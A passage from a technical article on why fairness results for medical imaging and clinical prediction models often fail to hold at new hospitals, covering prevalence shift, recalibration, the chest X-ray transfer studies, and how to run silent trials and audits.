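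This repair assumes that the model's inputs are distributed the same way at both hospitals among B's ill patients and among its well patients, and that only the proportion who are ill differs. But prevalence can also rise because the new hospital sees more patients with risk factors that are already included in the model. The scores are then already correct, and the repair would make them wrong. In the example where every patient has a risk of either 55% or 5%, 200 of B's 2,000 patients at the old hospital had the higher risk. The table gives two ways prevalence among 2,000 patients could reach 20%.

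| | Same kinds of patient, more of them ill | More high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who score 55% | 300, of whom 220 are ill | 600, of whom 330 are ill |
| Patients who score 5% | 1,700, of whom 180 are ill | 1,400, of whom 70 are ill |
| Average score before the repair | 12.5% | 20% |
| Average score after the repair | 20% | 29% |
| True / false positive rate at a cut-off of 20% | 55% / 5% | 82.5% / 17% |

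A hospital can tell these cases apart by comparing the average score with the observed rate of illness before it changes anything. In the right-hand column, B's error rates have also risen to match A's, although the model is unchanged. A gap can appear or disappear at a new hospital only because the mix of patients is different.

The repair also fails if the new hospital's scanner changes the model's scores, or if prevalence rose only because the hospital records milder cases as disease. In both cases, the scores of patients recorded as ill are distributed differently than before.

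If the hospital does not yet know B's prevalence, it can estimate it from the share of patients flagged:

prevalence = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the old rates of 55% and 5%, a flagged share of 15% gives an estimated prevalence of (0.15 − 0.05) / 0.50, or 20%, which is correct for the left-hand column. In the right-hand column, the model flags 30%, so the formula gives 50%, but the true prevalence is 20%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proposes estimating each group's prevalence at the new site before choosing thresholds. Such estimates depend on the same assumption as the repair, so it is safer to estimate prevalence from a sample of confirmed diagnoses.

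When the assumption holds, error rates that are equal across groups stay equal if prevalence changes, but the shares flagged do not. Parikh and colleagues proved the corresponding result for internal features. If the groups' features are alike within each diagnosis, which is the goal of CDANN, they stay alike when one group's prevalence changes. If the features are alike across whole groups, which is the goal of DANN, they generally do not. In their test, the difference in the share flagged grew from 2 to 19 percentage points under the DANN goal as the groups' prevalences diverged. Under the CDANN goal, the equalised odds gap stayed between 3 and 5 points.

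Several things usually change at once when a model moves to another hospital. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* describes a model of prolonged opioid use that was applied to US veterans, among whom the outcome was more common. AUROC fell, differences between subgroups grew, and the differences in AUROC persisted after retraining. The researchers attributed much of this to the higher prevalence. But a change in prevalence alone doesn't affect AUROC, so the veterans must also have differed in other ways.

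### 3,456 chest X-ray models and five outside datasets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of transfer in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR to predict four labels: no finding, pleural effusion, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart. They defined groups by age, sex, race, or sex and race together, which gives 16 combinations of label and attribute. For each combination, they compared six algorithms: ERM, resampling, GroupDRO, DANN, CDANN, and a method that averages the network's parameters over training. With 12 settings per algorithm and three runs per setting, they trained 3,456 models in total.

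The five outside datasets differ greatly from MIMIC-CXR and from one another.

| Dataset | Location | No finding | Effusion | Pneumothorax | Aged 80 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (training) | Boston | 39.8% | 20.0% | 3.4% | 15.1% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 10.0% | 38.6% | 8.7% | 16.0% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 53.8% | 11.9% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | Not recorded | Not recorded | 28.4% | 0.9% |
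| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 34.9% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 22.6% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 41.2% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% |

For each attribute, the researchers compared how often the networks missed disease in two large groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. On new patients from Boston, ordinary networks had age gaps of up to 30 percentage points. The gap for an enlarged heart was 20 points, and GroupDRO and DANN closed it while keeping a similar AUROC. Resampling narrowed some gaps. When the researchers gave the test groups equal prevalence and balanced them by age and race, some of the ordinary networks' gaps shrank but significant ones remained, so prevalence was not the only cause.

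Among the models for "no finding", those with smaller gaps between groups in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in calibration error. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race together. Fairer models for "no finding" and for effusion also had lower average precision and F1 scores.

### Why the results at home look better than the benchmarks

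Zhang and colleagues and the MEDFAIR team found no method that reliably improved on ordinary or balanced training, even though both used some of the same algorithms and data as Yang and colleagues. The findings differ mostly because the teams measured different things. The first two teams mainly tested whether the worst-served group's AUROC rose. Yang and colleagues tested whether a gap in one error rate, at a chosen cut-off, could shrink without a loss of AUROC. A method can shrink that gap by shifting one group's scores, much as a separate threshold would, without ranking the group's patients any better.

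The studies also chose their models differently. Yang and colleagues plotted all the models for a given label and attribute and highlighted those with the smallest gap at each level of AUROC. Of the 216 models in each such comparison, 36 used ERM and 180 used the five alternatives, so the alternatives had five times as many chances to be highlighted. The benchmarks selected one version of each method by a fixed rule. MEDFAIR then averaged each method's ranks across datasets, so an unusually good result on one dataset had little effect.

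These differences do not fully resolve the conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that AUROC had dropped sharply by the time adversarial training satisfied equalised odds. However, they compared ethnic groups and closed the gaps in both error rates, whereas the clearest success in the 2024 study concerned age and a single error rate. Closing one gap is easier because the model can compensate through the other error rate.

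### Fair in Boston, less fair elsewhere

For all 16 combinations, models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC on the outside images, but fairness was much less predictable. For effusion, with groups defined by age, the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98, so the fairest model in Boston was also a good choice for other hospitals. For pneumothorax, with groups defined by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 combinations had a negative correlation, and three more had a positive one below 0.5.

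The individual correlations are uncertain. The correlation of −0.50 has a reported P value of 0.0044, which implies about 31 models. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.7 to −0.2. Among the outside datasets, only CheXpert records race, so this result describes transfer from Boston to Stanford, not to hospitals in general.

The main analysis pooled the outside datasets for age and sex, and pooling can itself create gaps between groups. NIH supplies about 39% of the pooled images of patients aged 18 to 40 but only about 1% of those aged 80 to 100, based on the published totals. If the model handles NIH images badly for some technical reason, the result will look like a difference between age groups. Lotfinia and colleagues saw something similar with race. Of their 117 classifiers, 40 had a significant race difference in AUROC when patients from all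 the hospitals were pooled, but none had one when each hospital was analyzed separately.

Despite these reservations, the study gives good reason not to rely on a fairness result from the developer's own hospital. MEDFAIR's external tests support this conclusion, since no algorithm significantly outperformed ERM in them either.

### Splitting an outside gap into its parts

A gap at a new hospital may have existed from the start, or it may arise because the model deteriorates more in one group than in the other. Yang and colleagues separate these with a simple identity:

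outside gap = home gap + (change in group 1) − (change in group 2)

Here the gap is group 1's error rate minus group 2's, and each change is the outside rate minus the home rate.

Their example is an ordinary network trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR. Between the two datasets, the share of ill patients classified as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men, and the reported gap on MIMIC-CXR was 3.2 points. Both the article and its preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), give the CheXpert gap as −0.1. If the gap is women minus men, the MIMIC-CXR gap should then be −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0. A CheXpert gap of +0.1 gives the reported 3.2, and rounding cannot explain the difference. The printed CheXpert gap was probably calculated as men minus women.

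Whichever sign is right, almost all of the 3.2-point gap outside Stanford arose because performance fell more for one sex than for the other. A perfect correction at Stanford would have removed only about 0.1 points of it. According to the preprint, the model had moved to a different operating point on the ROC curves, so new thresholds for each sex might have closed the gap, but the researchers did not try this.

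The identity shows which group the classifier performs worse on, but not why. For example, if women at the new hospital have more bedside X-rays, the problem may be the type of image, in which case a threshold for each image type would be better than one for each sex.

### Choosing the model that encodes least about the group

A developer without outside data needs another way to guess which model will stay fair. Yang and colleagues found that, in Boston, networks whose internal features revealed more about a patient's group tended to have larger gaps. The five correlations they highlight range from 0.59 (pneumothorax and sex) to 0.82 (no finding and age). They therefore tested whether developers should choose the model whose features reveal the least about group.

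Researchers compared eight rules for selecting a model, considering only models with an AUROC close to that of the best ordinary model. For each of 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute, they measured how much larger the selected model's subgroup gap was than that of the fairest available model at the outside site. On average, selecting the model with the least group information led to smaller outside gaps than selecting the model with the smallest gap at the original site. In a separate comparison of algorithms, DANN had the smallest outside gap.

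The reported P values, 9.6 × 10^−94 for least group information against smallest home gap and 1.86 × 10^−117 for DANN against ERM, are too small to come from comparing 42 results with 42 others. The researchers used a rank-sum test, which measures how often results in one set exceed those in the other. Even if every result in one set beat every result in the other, the P value would be about 6 × 10^−25, which is one divided by the number of ways to split 84 results into two equal sets.

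The researchers apparently ran the test on their 1,000 bootstrap draws instead. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the same data, so the draws are not independent evidence. Drawing 10,000 would make the P value far smaller without adding any patients or hospitals.

The P values can be used to estimate the size of the differences. If each set held 1,000 roughly normal draws with a similar spread, a P value of 9.6 × 10^−94 corresponds to averages about one standard deviation apart. Two independent estimates with that difference and that uncertainty would give a P value of about 0.24, or about 0.20 for DANN against ERM. A paired comparison within each setting could be more convincing, because both methods used the same data, but the article does not report one.

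The 42 settings also overlap heavily, since many reuse the same images with a different attribute. CheXpert contributes 16 (each of four labels paired with each of four attributes), NIH, PadChest and VinDr eight each, and SIIM two. Choosing the model that reveals least about the group is reasonable, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the P values suggest.

Two studies from 2026 are relevant to this idea, though neither repeats the test. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used a formula to remove the age, sex and race information that could be recovered with a linear model from the features of existing image encoders. They then trained small disease classifiers on what remained. On CheXpert, disease had been missed more often in patients under 40 than in the largest age group. This gap fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with one encoder and from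 13.6 to 10.1 with another, while AUROC fell by about 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. For patients over 80, the first encoder's gap changed from −2.7 to +3.5 points, so disease was now missed slightly more often than in the largest age group instead of slightly less often.

This supports a link between group information and unequal errors, but only at one hospital. The researchers also trained classifiers on NIH images and found a different pattern of gaps, but they did not train on one dataset and test on the other. The removal was also incomplete, because a more flexible probe could still identify sex in the second encoder with an AUROC of 0.994.

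Parikh and colleagues recommend keeping the smallest amount of group information that still allows accurate and fair prediction, rather than removing all of it. Their preference for CDANN's goal seems to conflict with DANN's success in the outside tests. The two are compatible if DANN removed only part of the group information, and that part came from peculiarities of the Boston images. A developer could still use the selection rule to choose between models with similar accuracy and calibration, as long as the hospital then checks the result.

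### Diagnosing a shift in skin images and intensive care records

Repairing a shift requires knowing what has changed. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, developed a test for this and applied it to two models. The test needs a modest sample from the new site and a diagram of which variables influence which. For skin images, the diagram assumes that age and sex influence both the diagnosis and the image, and that the diagnosis influences the image. The test then proceeds as follows:

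1. Compare age and sex at the two sites.
2. Weight the patients so that age and sex match, then compare how common each diagnosis is.
3. Weight them so that age, sex and diagnosis all match, then compare the images, summarised by a network's outputs.

The earlier variables cannot explain a difference that remains after weighting. If a difference appears only in the first step, the hospitals differ in whom they treat, and a correction made at one has a good chance of holding at the other. Error rates can also stay equal when a difference appears in the second step, but they may not if images differ between the hospitals for patients of the same age, sex and diagnosis.

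The skin model learned to recognise 26 common conditions, plus a category for all others, from 12,024 cases at a US teledermatology service. A prediction counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the model's top three. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on new US patients, but by 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. A developer who tested the model only on the US patients could reasonably have called it fair.

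All three steps found differences. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency even after weighting for age and sex, and the images still differed after weighting for diagnosis as well. For example, older women with a common type of benign growth had a median of five photographs per case in Colombia and three in the United States. A prevalence correction could have addressed only some of these differences.

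The second model used data from intensive care patients' first 24 hours to predict which of them would stay more than three days. All the patients came from one Boston hospital. The researchers trained the model on 80% of the 17,641 patients in general medical, surgical and trauma units, then tested it on a held-out 10% of those patients and on 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The cardiac patients were older, more often male (65% against 50%), and had different treatments and other illnesses. The difference in accuracy between the sexes rose from 1 point in the general units to 2.7 points in the cardiac units. The largest difference between age groups was about 7 points in both, but accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was among the lowest in the general units and among the highest in the cardiac units.

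The researchers then adjusted the model's predictions to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units.

| | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap between age groups, before | 7 points | About 7 points |
| Accuracy gap between age groups, after | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |
| Equalised odds gap, after | Almost 0 | 0.16 (0.05 before) |

The correction worked almost perfectly on patients like those it was developed on, but it tripled the equalised odds gap on the others. This is to be expected when the model serves different age groups badly in different units. An adjustment that favours an age group because the model serves it badly will add to that group's advantage in a unit where the model already serves it well.

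The diagnostic test can miss a real difference when the sample is small, so finding none does not prove that a correction will transfer. The result also depends on the diagram, which can't include a cause that nobody recorded. In the intensive care data, the reason for admission probably explained many of the differences, but the model did not have it.

### Introducing a model at a new hospital

A hospital should not assume that a model has been tested outside the place where it was built. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation and relied on the developer's own assessment. Schrouff and colleagues recommend that a hospital run a silent trial before a model influences care. In a silent trial, the model scores real patients but clinicians do not see the results.

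The length of the trial depends on the smallest gap the hospital needs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups' true positive rates, r₁ and r₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / d²

ill patients. The table applies this to a group with a rate of 80% and another with a lower rate.

| True positive rates | Ill patients needed in each group | Patients needed if prevalence is 20% | Patients needed if prevalence is 10% |
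|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 80 | 400 | 800 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 1,450 | 2,900 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 5,450 | 10,900 |

These numbers refer to patients, not images. Ten X-rays of one person contain much less information than X-rays of ten people. When Lotfinia and colleagues accounted for repeated images, the difference in false positive rates expected by chance was typically more than twice what the image count alone implied. Past cases with confirmed diagnoses can shorten the wait, provided the hospital still uses the same scanners and labels disease the same way.

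The trial also has to establish the diagnosis of patients the model clears, or at least of a random sample of them. If only flagged patients get further tests, missed cases are never recorded and every group's true positive rate looks too high.

The hospital can then compare each group's prevalence, average score, AUROC, true and false positive rates, and calibration with the developer's figures. The pattern suggests what to do next:

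- If AUROC is similar but the average score differs from the observed risk, recalibration is probably enough.
- If calibration is good but the error rates differ, the hospital has to decide whether equal error rates or one level of risk matters more for this use.
- If AUROC has fallen in one group, a new threshold will not restore it. The model needs further training on local patients, or the hospital should not use it for that group.
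- If the results look implausible, experts should relabel a sample before anyone adjusts the model.

The hospital should also repeat the comparison within each type of image and each age band where the samples are large enough, since a difference between race groups may really be a difference between portable and fixed machines.

Recalibration should start with the fewest parameters that correct the problem. In the first version of the prevalence example, it is enough to add 0.81, the natural logarithm of 2.25, to the log-odds of B's scores. Even one constant is uncertain in a small sample. If the hospital has 250 patients from B, 50 of them ill, the corrected risk of 36% could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 45%. For a smaller group, it may be better to use the correction estimated from all patients unless the group's own results clearly contradict it. The hospital should test the new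 scores or thresholds on patients it did not use to set them, because a threshold looks best on the patients used to set it.

A correction that passes this test may still fail later. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* warns that patient populations drift over time, and that a model with fair results on past records may behave differently in live care. The share of each group that the model flags is quickest to monitor because it requires no diagnoses. A sudden change in that share calls for an investigation, but a stable share does not prove that the model is flagging the right patients.

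Error rates take longer to check. If 20 ill patients from group B arrive each month, the hospital needs four months to collect the 80 required to detect a 20-point gap and more than 14 months to collect the 290 required for a 10-point gap. Waiting for the next scheduled audit could leave a serious problem undetected for a year, so the hospital should repeat the audit as soon as it installs a new scanner, changes how it records diagnoses, starts referring different patients or receives a new version of the model.
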